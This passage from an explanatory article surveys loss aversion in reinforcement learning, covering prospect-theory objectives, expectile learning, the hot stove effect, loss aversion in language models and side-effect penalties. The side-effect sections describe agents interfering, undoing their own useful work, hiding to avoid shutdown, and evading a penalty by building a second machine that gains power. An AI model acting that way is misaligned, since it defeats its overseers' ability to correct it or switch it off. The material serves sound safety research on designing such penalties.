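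Adding the running total to the state fixes this. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent needs to know only the current state, the running total and the time for any objective that depends only on the distribution of total reward. The drawback is that the agent must learn what to do for every combination of state and total.

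#### Cumulative prospect theory

The 1992 version of prospect theory adds a distortion of probabilities to the loss-averse curve. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use it as the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. For a random return X, they define the value

C(X) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz,

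with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Here u⁺ is the subjective size of a gain and u⁻ that of a loss, including the factor λ. Without w⁺ and w⁻, each integral is an ordinary average. These two functions inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones. They usually have the form

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η),

with η = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 percent chance of a gain then counts as about 5.5 percent, and a 50 percent chance as about 42 percent.

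The theory distorts the probability of getting at least a certain amount. The original 1979 theory instead distorted the probability of each separate amount, which can lead to absurd choices. For example, a lottery might have 20 equally likely prizes, all slightly below $100. The formula raises each prize's probability from 0.05 to about 0.13, so together the prizes count as about 2.6 times their average. An agent would prefer this lottery to a sure $100, even though every prize is smaller. This choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some. In the cumulative version, the weights of the 20 prizes add up to 1.

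Probability distortion can also make it best to choose at random. Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.5, option B gives a reward of 22 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise give nothing. With η = 0.61 and no other distortion, A is worth 4.21 and B is worth 4.10. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 5 percent chance of 22 and a 25 percent chance of 10, which is worth 4.76. Without the distortion, a mixture is never worth more than the better option. Lepel and Barakat attribute the need for random policies to this distortion, because a deterministic policy that remembers past rewards is enough when only the curve for gains and losses is nonlinear.

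#### Learning from whole episodes

To estimate C(X), Prashanth and colleagues run the policy many times and sort the returns. The weight of a gain is w⁺ of the share of episodes that did at least as well, minus w⁺ of the share that did better. The weight of a loss is w⁻ of the share that did at least as badly, minus w⁻ of the share that did worse. The algorithm then estimates C(X) twice, once with all the policy's parameters shifted slightly in a random direction and once with them shifted the opposite way. It uses the difference between the two estimates to decide which way to move the parameters.

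This takes many episodes. With a smooth weighting function, halving the error requires about four times as many episodes. Human-like weighting functions are very steep near 0 and 1, and with η = 0.61 the guarantee requires about ten times as many episodes to halve the error.

Prashanth and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic lights. The reference point was the delay on each path under fixed-schedule lights, and λ was 2.25. The agent trained on the full theory got the highest score, followed by one without probability distortion and one that minimised average delay. They scored all three by the full theory, so the result confirms that the algorithm optimises its own objective but doesn't show whether drivers would prefer the outcome. The fixed lights scored −46.14 even though they supplied the reference point, presumably because delays varied randomly and those above the reference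 counted for more than those the same amount below it.

Lepel and Barakat found a more direct way to improve the policy. They proved that the gradient of C is

E[φ(G) Σ ∇ log π(a|h)],

where the sum covers all the actions in an episode and h is the history before each action. Without probability distortion, φ(G) is just v(G). With it, φ(G) also depends on how the return ranks among the policy's other returns, which the algorithm estimates from a second batch of episodes. On grids of increasing size, this method coped better than random shifts of the parameters.

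In a simple test, the agent chose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. A second test reversed all the signs. An ordinary agent took the option with the better average both times, gambling for gains and accepting the sure loss. The prospect-theory agent took the sure gain and gambled on losses, as people often do. Its choices come from the flattening of the value curve and the distortion of probabilities, not from loss aversion. The first test contains no losses, and in the second λ multiplies both options equally, so any positive λ would produce the same choices.

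#### Deep CPT-RL

Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) applied the theory in *Deep CPT-RL* to a neural network that steered a simulated robot through a crowd. Random shifts work poorly with many parameters, so they first trained the whole network to maximise average reward. They then reset the last layer and retrained it to maximise the prospect-theory value, keeping the other layers frozen. For comparison, they retrained other copies to maximise either average reward or the average of the worst 25 percent of returns, a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

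The robot started 10 metres from its goal among ten pedestrians who could not see it. It gained 0.1 for each metre of progress and lost 0.02 at each step, and a collision ended the episode. A fixed reference point would have favoured robots that crashed early, since they lose little time. Markowitz and colleagues therefore started the reference point at 0.5 and lowered it in proportion to the robot's progress, down to 0.2 at the goal, which allowed more time to robots that got further. They tested each network 5,000 times, and again with 11 to 15 pedestrians:

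| Objective | Pedestrians | Mean reward | 1st percentile of reward | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 10 | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| Prospect theory | 10 | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |
| CVaR | 10 | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| Average reward | 11–15 | 0.358 | −0.066 | 18.8% |
| Prospect theory | 11–15 | 0.375 | −0.123 | 24.0% |
| CVaR | 11–15 | 0.239 | −0.020 | 1.8% |

The prospect-theory robot moved about 5 percent more slowly than the average-reward robot and reached the goal more often. The CVaR robot avoided the worst results but almost never reached the goal. In crowds larger than those used in training, the prospect-theory robot's worst results were worse than the average-reward robot's, so its more cautious behavior did not fully generalize.

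The prospect-theory robot also earned a higher average reward than the robot trained to maximise average reward. This could not happen if both had found the best policies for their objectives. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the objective's effect on training, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of a better attitude to risk. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth, 2025) reports a similar result for objectives that distort probabilities but have no reference point. In three simulated tasks, its risk-seeking agents earned more on average than risk-neutral ones.

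### The prediction error

The third method changes how the agent learns from surprises. After each step, the agent computes its prediction error δ and updates its estimate by

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ if δ ≥ 0, and V(s) ← V(s) + ηλδ if δ < 0,

where η is again a small step size. Suppose a state leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance. An ordinary agent learns a value of 5. With λ = 2, an estimate of 5 is too high to last, because a win pushes it up by 5η and a failure pushes it down by 10η. It falls until the two pushes balance:

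10 − V = 2(V − 0), so V = 3.33.

This number is called an expectile. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as the estimate that minimises squared errors when errors in one direction are weighted more heavily than errors in the other. With equal weights, the expectile is the mean. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning with unequal weights converges to an expectile, and links such learning to the brain. Parkinson's patients learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good outcomes when on it.

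Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed this method in 2002. They multiplied positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, so λ = (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), and κ = 1/3 gives λ = 2. As κ approaches 1, the weight on positive errors approaches zero and the estimate approaches the worst possible outcome. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ortega, 2021) calls the rule a heuristic because it does not correspond to the exponential measures of risk used in control theory. The paper proposes replacing the abrupt change in weight at zero with a smooth one, which makes the learned value depend on the mean and variance of the outcomes.

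Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) generalised the method to any increasing function u of the prediction error in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that Q-learning still converges if the slope of u stays between two positive limits, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A function made of two straight lines with slopes 1 and λ meets the slope condition. The prospect theory curve is infinitely steep at zero, so a designer has to replace its centre with something less steep to meet the condition.

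#### What the agent optimises

The prediction-error method keeps a form of the Bellman equation, with an expectile in place of the average at each step. In the example, the agent acts as if the chance of 10 were one third. More generally, *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the values equal those of an ordinary agent in a world where an opponent can shift the probabilities against it, within limits. A designer might therefore use the method to prepare an agent for conditions slightly worse than those in training.

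Taking an expectile at every step can give a different value from taking one expectile of the whole return. Suppose an agent wins 10 if two coin tosses both come up heads. If it sees both results at once, it has a 25 percent chance of 10, and the learned value is 1.43. If it sees them one at a time, the state after the first head is worth 3.33, and an even chance of reaching that state is worth only 1.11. The chance of winning is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent lowers the value for risk twice. Adding stages to a task can thus make an agent more pessimistic about it.

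Each form has its own algorithms. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses the step-by-step form and proves that learning the values of a given policy converges. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) derives a policy gradient for the expectile of the whole return. That expectile is 1.43 regardless of how the agent learns the results.

The prediction-error method uses the agent's own current expectation as the reference point, so the zero of the reward scale does not matter. Potential-based shaping does not matter either. It changes the reward by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and shifts the value estimates by −Φ, and the two changes cancel within each prediction error. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for a round trip with a predictable rise and fall.

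The same property makes the method unsuitable for preventing predictable harm. If a shortcut breaks a vase every time, the agent soon learns to expect the breakage. The prediction error then goes to zero, so the extra weight has no effect and the agent counts only the ordinary penalty for the vase. If the shortcut breaks a vase only half the time, the extra weight does apply. The agent may therefore choose a route that always causes moderate damage over one that causes slightly less on average but is unpredictable.

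### How the placements compare

The table gives the values that the three methods assign to the same options:

| Option | Each reward | Whole return | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, then −8 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Even chance of 10 or −8 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Two tosses for 10 or −8, one after the other | −6 | −2 | −4 |

The three columns agree only when λ = 1, which removes the extra weight on losses. Weighting each reward penalises a guaranteed loss that the agent later recovers, while the other two methods do not. Only the prediction-error method lowers the value of a gamble that contains no losses. All three methods give different values for the two tosses, because weighting the whole return lets a win on one toss offset a loss on the other.

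Designers can also combine these methods or apply loss aversion elsewhere. Lepel and Barakat describe work by Ramasubramanian and colleagues that applies cumulative prospect theory to each period's cost and then adds up the results, which makes Bellman recursion possible again. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), agents playing repeated games learn their payoffs by ordinary Q-learning and apply prospect theory only when they choose an action. This leaves the learned values undistorted, so a designer could change λ later without retraining them, at least if the agent had tried every option often enough. Training methods for language models can also put extra weight on negative advantages.

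Shen and colleagues compared two of the placements as models of human learning. Thirty people played 80 rounds of an investment game, choosing three times per round whether to invest 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a share. Each choice also affected which share they saw next. Bold investors followed a path that earned 90 per round on average, while the most cautious path lost 9.75. Seventeen people mostly took the bold path, and six mostly took the most cautious one.

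Shen and colleagues fitted three models to these choices and compared them by a score that penalises extra parameters. Applying a curve to each reward improved the score by only 23 points over ordinary Q-learning, whereas applying the same kind of curve to the prediction error improved it by 500. This is strong evidence that the prediction-error model describes these players better, but it doesn't show that they were loss-averse. For most players, the fitted curve flattened in both directions, which means caution about good surprises and risk-taking after bad ones. Shen and colleagues also left the whole-return method out of the comparison, even though the players saw their total at the end of each round.

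## Loss-averse behaviour from an ordinary reward

An agent can act as if losses mattered more than gains even when nobody has given losses extra weight. This can happen because some losses end the agent's chance of earning anything more. It can also happen because the agent learns only from the options it tries, so it may never find out that an option that went badly once is good.

### Failure that ends all future reward

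Chen studied an agent whose state is a single number, S, such as the money left in an account. If S falls to zero or below, the agent receives a penalty and no further reward. At each step it chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which adds W with probability p and otherwise subtracts L. The reward is the change in S, so losing 10 counts as much as gaining 10.

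In one example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average of +5.1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would always take the risk. The best policy takes it only when S is above 30. When S is 30 or less, a single loss would end all future reward, so the agent takes the safe action until it can survive a loss. The walking robot that lost all future reward when it fell learned to walk cautiously for the same reason.

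To measure the asymmetry, Chen divides the value that the agent would lose after a loss by the value it would gain after a win:

λ*(S) = [V(S) − V(S − L)] / [V(S + W) − V(S)].

If wins and losses are the same size and V is a straight line, the ratio is 1. It exceeds 1 where V flattens as S grows.

For equal-sized wins and losses, the long-run ratio has a simple formula. Far from failure, the agent always takes the risky action. If failure were impossible, every state would have the same value, the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Let u be the amount by which the danger of failure lowers that value. Each win multiplies u by some number z below 1, and each loss divides it by z. Today's u must equal the discounted average of tomorrow's, so

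u = γ[p·zu + (1 − p)·u/z], which gives γ[pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1.

A loss lowers the agent's value by u/z − u, and a win raises it by u − zu. The ratio is therefore

λ* = (1/z − 1)/(1 − z) = 1/z.

With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.65, multiplying through by z gives 0.6175z² − z + 0.3325 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is z = 0.467, so λ* = 2.14. The ratio λ* is 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 4.34 at p = 0.80.

The figure of 2.14 is close to the classic human estimate of 2.25, but Chen warns that λ* is a ratio of slopes in the value function, not a preference. Suppose the agent is far from failure, wins and losses are both 10, and the safe action adds 1. Chen's agent takes the risky action, which earns 3 on average. It chooses by immediate reward because a win or a loss barely changes its future value at that distance. An agent that multiplied each loss by 2.14 would value the risky action at 6.5 − 7.49 = −0.99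 and take the safe action. The ratio also grows as losses become rarer, and the size of the failure penalty does not affect it. The agent's caution near zero is therefore better evidence of loss-averse behaviour than the long-run ratio.

Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of parameters. In 343 of them, both actions produced a gain on average, and the risky one produced the larger gain. A general formula that allows wins and losses to differ in size matched the long-run ratios in these cases with a median error of 0.14 percent. Making losses larger than wins raised the ratio. But in all 48 combinations that tested this, the possibility of failure contributed more to the ratio's excess over 1 than the unequal sizes did.

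### Gambling near failure

When every action lowers S on average, the agent takes risks near failure instead of avoiding them. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average of −18. Failure carries a penalty of 100,000. At S = 10, the safe action means immediate failure, but a successful gamble raises S to 40, which is three safe steps from failure. Discounting reduces the penalty's present value by about 5 percent for each step of delay, so the agent gambles in the 16 states nearest failure. In all 69 combinations where both actions lowered S on average and the risky one lowered it more, the best policy gambled in the states closest to failure.

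People also tend to gamble when they are losing, but this agent gambles because of the penalty, not because of a curved value function. Without a penalty, the agent at S = 10 would take the safe action and fail at once, because it would lose 16 and then nothing more, while the gamble loses at least 18 on average. A designer who raises the penalty to make an agent careful may therefore make it gamble when it has no good options.

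Chen also checked whether a Q-learning agent would learn the same values without knowing the probabilities. After 500,000 episodes, its values correlated with the exact ones at 0.980 in the growing example and 1.000 in the declining one. Values can correlate highly and still give inaccurate ratios of small differences, so this supports the general pattern more than any particular λ*. The agent also had unusually good conditions for learning, because it took a random action half the time and its initial estimates were high enough to encourage it to try everything.

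### The hot stove effect

An agent that learns only from the options it chooses develops a bias against risky and unfamiliar ones, even if it weighs gains and losses equally. It keeps choosing options it overestimates and so discovers the mistake, but it avoids options it underestimates and so never corrects them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and may then avoid cold stoves too, never learning that they are safe.

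Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even when the agent only tries a bad-looking option less often. In one example, an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 is expected to fall to 2/12, or 0.17, after the ten extra tries, while an initial average of −1 is expected to rise only to −0.67 after the single extra try. Over many learners, the mean estimate is −0.141. More variable payoffs increase the bias, and more tries eventually remove it.

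The bias can also determine what an agent does in the long run. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) analyses a choice between a lever that always pays 0 and one that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. The agent usually pulls the lever with the better average so far but sometimes picks at random. If the random picks become rarer but never stop, the probability that the agent chooses the sure lever approaches 1. The agent pulls the risky lever often while its average is above zero, so a run of losses soon takes the average below zero. After that, only the rare random pulls can bring it back up.

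Both levers give the same average reward here, so the agent loses nothing on average by choosing the sure one. But Haupt and Narayanan found that the bias can persist for a while even when the risky option is better. They propose adding a bonus to options the agent has rarely tried, or giving more weight to rewards from choices that were unlikely at the time. Either change removes the preference for the sure lever under the conditions they analysed.

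Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found the same preference in simulated bees. A program evolved the bees' learning rules by selecting the bees that collected the most nectar, and the reward was just the amount of nectar. The bees then chose between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. They preferred the constant flowers, even if they had evolved without variable flowers.

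The bees' learning rates were about 0.8, so one empty flower could cut an estimate of 1 to 0.2, well below the 0.5 available elsewhere. Niv and colleagues proved that the preference exists at any learning rate above zero and grows with the rate. Slower learning therefore weakens the preference, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes an agent persist longer with options that really are bad.

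The hot stove effect is closer to risk aversion than to loss aversion, since the bees never received a negative reward. It also gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 with 90 percent probability and −9 with 10 percent probability, for an average of zero. After four tries, 66 percent of agents have not seen the loss and value the option at +1.

### Counting the same danger twice

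If failure is final, an ordinary return already accounts for the future rewards the agent would lose by failing. A designer who adds a loss weight because failure is irreversible therefore counts that loss twice.

Suppose a robot can work slowly and earn a reward of 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 with γ = 0.9. It can instead work fast and earn 2 per step, with a 5 percent chance at each step of a crash that subtracts 10. If someone restarts the robot after every crash, working fast earns an average of 1.5 per step and is worth 15. If a crash is final, working fast is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 10.3, which is still slightly better than working slowly. Doubling the penalty for a crash as well lowers the value of working fast to 6.9, so the robot works slowly.

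The extra weight can still be right if a crash harms people in ways the reward leaves out, but the designer should then base the weight on that harm. The hot stove effect can add more caution during training, so a designer should check how the agent behaves with λ = 1 before increasing λ.

### Inferring loss aversion from behaviour

Because an ordinary reward can produce loss-averse behaviour, an observer cannot infer λ from an agent's choices without knowing its environment. The agent that chose between a sure 1 and a gamble that adds 24 or subtracts 30 has a reward with λ = 1 throughout. An observer who ignores the possibility of failure and assumes a kinked value function would calculate the gamble's value as 15.6 − 10.5λ. The observer would then infer that λ is above 1.39 when S is below 30, because the agent refuses the gamble, and below 1.39 when S is above 30, because the agent accepts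 it.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or preferences behind observed behaviour. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for agents that apply a curved or kinked function to their prediction errors. The method requires the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, and adjusts the function's parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

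Ratliff and Mazumdar studied this with simulated agents crossing a grid. In one experiment, they recorded 10,000 journeys by an agent whose prospect-theory curve gave losses twice the weight of gains. They fitted two prospect-theory curves and an exponential curve, which has no kink and no loss-aversion coefficient. All three reproduced the agent's most likely route. The fitted action probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for the prospect-theory curves and 5.4 for the exponential. The most likely route therefore could not show whether the agent was loss-averse, although the action probabilities gave some indication.

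The test was also easy, because Ratliff and Mazumdar fixed the discount factor, the reference point and the randomness of the agent's choices in advance. They judged success by how well the fitted policy matched the agent's, so the test does not show that the method recovers λ.

In the second example, a simulated passenger decides whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. The more loss-averse passengers took the ride more readily, because waiting carried a penalty and made the eventual ride less satisfying. An observer who did not know this could easily mistake their loss aversion for indifference to high prices.

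Even a single bet with known odds can leave λ undetermined. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares risky choices by people and language models, notes that when every outcome is a loss, only the product of λ and the chooser's decisiveness can be inferred from the choices. Doubling λ doubles the difference in value between two losing options, which makes the choice more consistent, but greater decisiveness would have the same effect.

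### Loss aversion in language models

Researchers usually measure loss aversion in language models by describing bets to them. These tests have no future reward to protect, so the possibility of final failure cannot explain the choices. Most estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient are close to 1.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. When the two options had the same average payoff, most models usually took the sure one, so they showed clearer risk aversion than loss aversion.

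*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 reasoning models under neutral conditions. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports values above 1 for some models and below 1 for others. Prospect theory described some models' choices poorly, so a fitted λ means little for them.

The results also depend on how the models are asked. When Marks and Vollberg asked nine models how single outcomes would feel, eight gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the difference disappeared for one and reversed slightly for the other.

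Context in the prompt raised ChatGPT-4o's λ, and it affects other models too. Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment to Qwen 2.5 before offering it bets. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the people in the experiment were loss-averse and about 0.94 when they favoured gains. That gap is wider than the range across the nine models Marks and Vollberg tested. Whether the experiment was said to have 43 or 10,583 participants made almost no difference.

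## Baselines taken from the state of the world

If a delivery robot's reward depends only on parcels and minutes, breaking a vase on the way does not lower that reward, however heavily the robot weights losses. One remedy is to compare the state of the world with a baseline state and subtract a penalty for the difference. This penalty can cover side effects that nobody listed in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed such penalties early on and named the choice of baseline as one difficulty.

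Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that such a penalty combines. At each step, the agent receives

r − μ·d(s, b),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world and b is the comparison state. The function d measures how far s is from b, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose both b and d, and either choice can create unwanted incentives.

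### Relative reachability

If the function d measures how hard it would be to return to the comparison state, the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as returning becomes impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states of the world the agent has made unreachable or slower to reach.

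In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γ^N,

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y. If the agent can never get there, R is zero. With γ = 1, reachability records only whether the agent can get to y at all. The penalty averages the losses over all |S| states of the world:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(b; y) − R(s; y)).

Because of the max, a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing, so it can't make up for one that has become harder to reach. This is an extreme form of loss aversion in which gains have no weight, so λ is infinite.

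### A vase on a conveyor belt

The effect of the comparison state is easiest to see in a very small world, adapted from the tests of Krakovna and colleagues. A vase stands on a conveyor belt. If the robot does nothing, the vase falls off at the next step and breaks for good. The robot can instead move it to a shelf, and can later put it back on the belt. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | Vase on belt | Vase on shelf | Vase broken |
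|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on belt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Vase on shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Vase broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the vase is broken and the comparison state has it on the belt, the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.63. The next table gives the penalties, before multiplication by μ, for three things the robot might do and three comparison states:

| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
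|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the vase to the shelf and leaves it | 0.06 at every step | 0.06 at every step | 0.06 once |
| Moves it to the shelf, then puts it back | 0.06, 0, then 0.63 at every step | 0.06, 0.03, then 0 | 0.06, 0.03, then 0 |

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the robot began. Suppose the belt carries a plate of sushi instead of a vase, and a customer at the end eats it. The numbers stay the same, with "eaten" in place of "broken". The robot receives a penalty of 0.63 at every step after the customer eats, but only 0.06 while the plate is on the shelf. It therefore takes away the customer's meal, although its task has nothing to do with sushi. Preventing a change that would have happened without the robot is called interference.

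An inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world with the state it would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten by then, so the robot receives no penalty for letting him eat and a penalty of 0.06 for taking the plate.

Now suppose that the belt carries the vase again and the designer rewards the robot once for saving it. The comparison state still contains a broken vase, so the robot is penalized 0.06 at every step that the vase stays on the shelf, for a total of 1.27 over 20 steps. If the robot puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, the total penalty is only 0.10. It therefore collects the reward and then undoes the effects of its own useful work by letting the vase break, a behavior called offsetting.

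*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing on only its latest step. Moving the vase to the shelf incurs a single penalty of 0.06. After that, doing nothing would leave the vase on the shelf, so the robot receives no penalty for leaving it there and a penalty of 0.03 for putting it back. The incentive to interfere doesn't return either, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

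### What the stepwise baseline misses

The stepwise baseline is poor at detecting delayed harm. Suppose the vase starts on the shelf and the robot puts it on the belt. The penalty for that step is 0.03, because the vase is still whole. The vase breaks one step later, but the penalty is then zero, because it would also have broken if the robot had done nothing on that step. The total penalty for destroying the vase is therefore 0.03, about half the penalty for saving one.

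One remedy is to simulate the future from both states, with the robot doing nothing, and compare the simulations instead of the present states. Krakovna and colleagues average the reachabilities over all future steps, weighting those k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k. This raises the penalty for putting the vase on the belt from 0.03 to 0.57. These simulations, called inaction rollouts, require a model that predicts how the world develops when the agent does nothing.

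Even with rollouts, the agent has no reason to prevent a harm that its earlier action will cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. After that, the baseline also includes the broken vase, since the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the vase is intact in the comparison state, and the agent closes the door.

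The stepwise baseline also fails to penalize harm that would follow from doing nothing. If a self-driving car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. The agent's actions are therefore always compared with a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Penalising gains as well

Turner and colleagues also changed the measure of difference. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and checks how well it could pursue each of them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return it could get on auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then did its best on i, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

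r − μ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers intended, so that they can still correct a badly written reward.

Relative reachability is roughly attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary reward for each state, except that it penalises only losses. Attainable utility preservation uses an absolute value, which penalises gains and losses equally, so its baseline works as a setpoint and its penalty is not loss-averse. Krakovna and colleagues note that either measure could penalise only losses or both gains and losses.

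Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, and this is the comparison state. If it hides, it can achieve far more than in that state, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero. A penalty on the absolute difference would be large.

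A penalty on all change also applies to improvements. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine that an agent running a chemical plant discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. The agent should use the discovery, but the penalty discourages it from doing so. A penalty on gained abilities is also easier to evade. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that such a penalty limits only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a second machine and let that machine gain the power. This does not get around a penalty on lost abilities.

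### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar measure from a simple idea: side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same world. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for its ability to complete possible future tasks,

μ·D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Each task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before then.

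This reward has no comparison state, and it produces interference. In the sushi example, if each of the three states is equally likely to be the future task, the average of Vᵢ is 0.90 while the plate is on the shelf and 0.33 after the customer has eaten, so the agent gains by keeping the food from the customer.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this with an imaginary second agent that starts from b, the state that would have resulted from inaction since the start. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both have completed it, so the value becomes

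Vᵢ(s, b) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))].

In a world without chance, this is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b). Keeping the food now has an average value of 0.27, and letting the customer eat still has 0.33. The incentives are the same as those of relative reachability, because

Vᵢ(b) − min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b)) = max(0, Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)),

and the agent cannot influence Vᵢ(b).

The paper also formally defines interference. An extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, when the agent has no task, some policy earns more of it than doing nothing does. The paper proves that the corrected reward creates no such incentive. The reward is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is Vᵢ(b), so no policy can earn more than Vᵢ(b) at any step, and doing nothing always earns that full amount.

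Comparing an agent's result with a baseline is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a visitor has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the visitor when the vase would fall, and should not break the vase itself when it would have survived. It therefore has to compare its result with the baseline outcome under the same chance events. A simulator can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it outside a simulator.

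### Tests in gridworlds

These methods date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers first tested them in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds of a few dozen squares. Krakovna and colleagues combined the three comparison states with three measures of difference: relative reachability, attainable utility and the difficulty of returning to the comparison state. They trained a Q-learning agent 20 times on each combination.

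The results in the sushi and vase worlds matched the small example. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to remove the sushi. With inaction since the start as the baseline, agents left the sushi alone, but most of the penalties made them put the rescued vase back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses and γ was 1, because the agent can still break the vase at any time, so saving it removes no options and incurs no penalty. With the absolute difference, saving the vase in the three-state example would incur a penalty of 0.67 per step, and agents in the experiment put it back. With the stepwise baseline, agents neither removed the sushi nor put the vase back.

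In another environment, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or to a spot where it could still be moved. Both pushes made the exact starting state unreachable, so the penalty based on the difficulty of returning to that state was the same for both. The agent therefore took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both prevented this.

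Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards. They took the full method, which uses the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and rollouts, and changed one part at a time:

| Method | Crate in a corner | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
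| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
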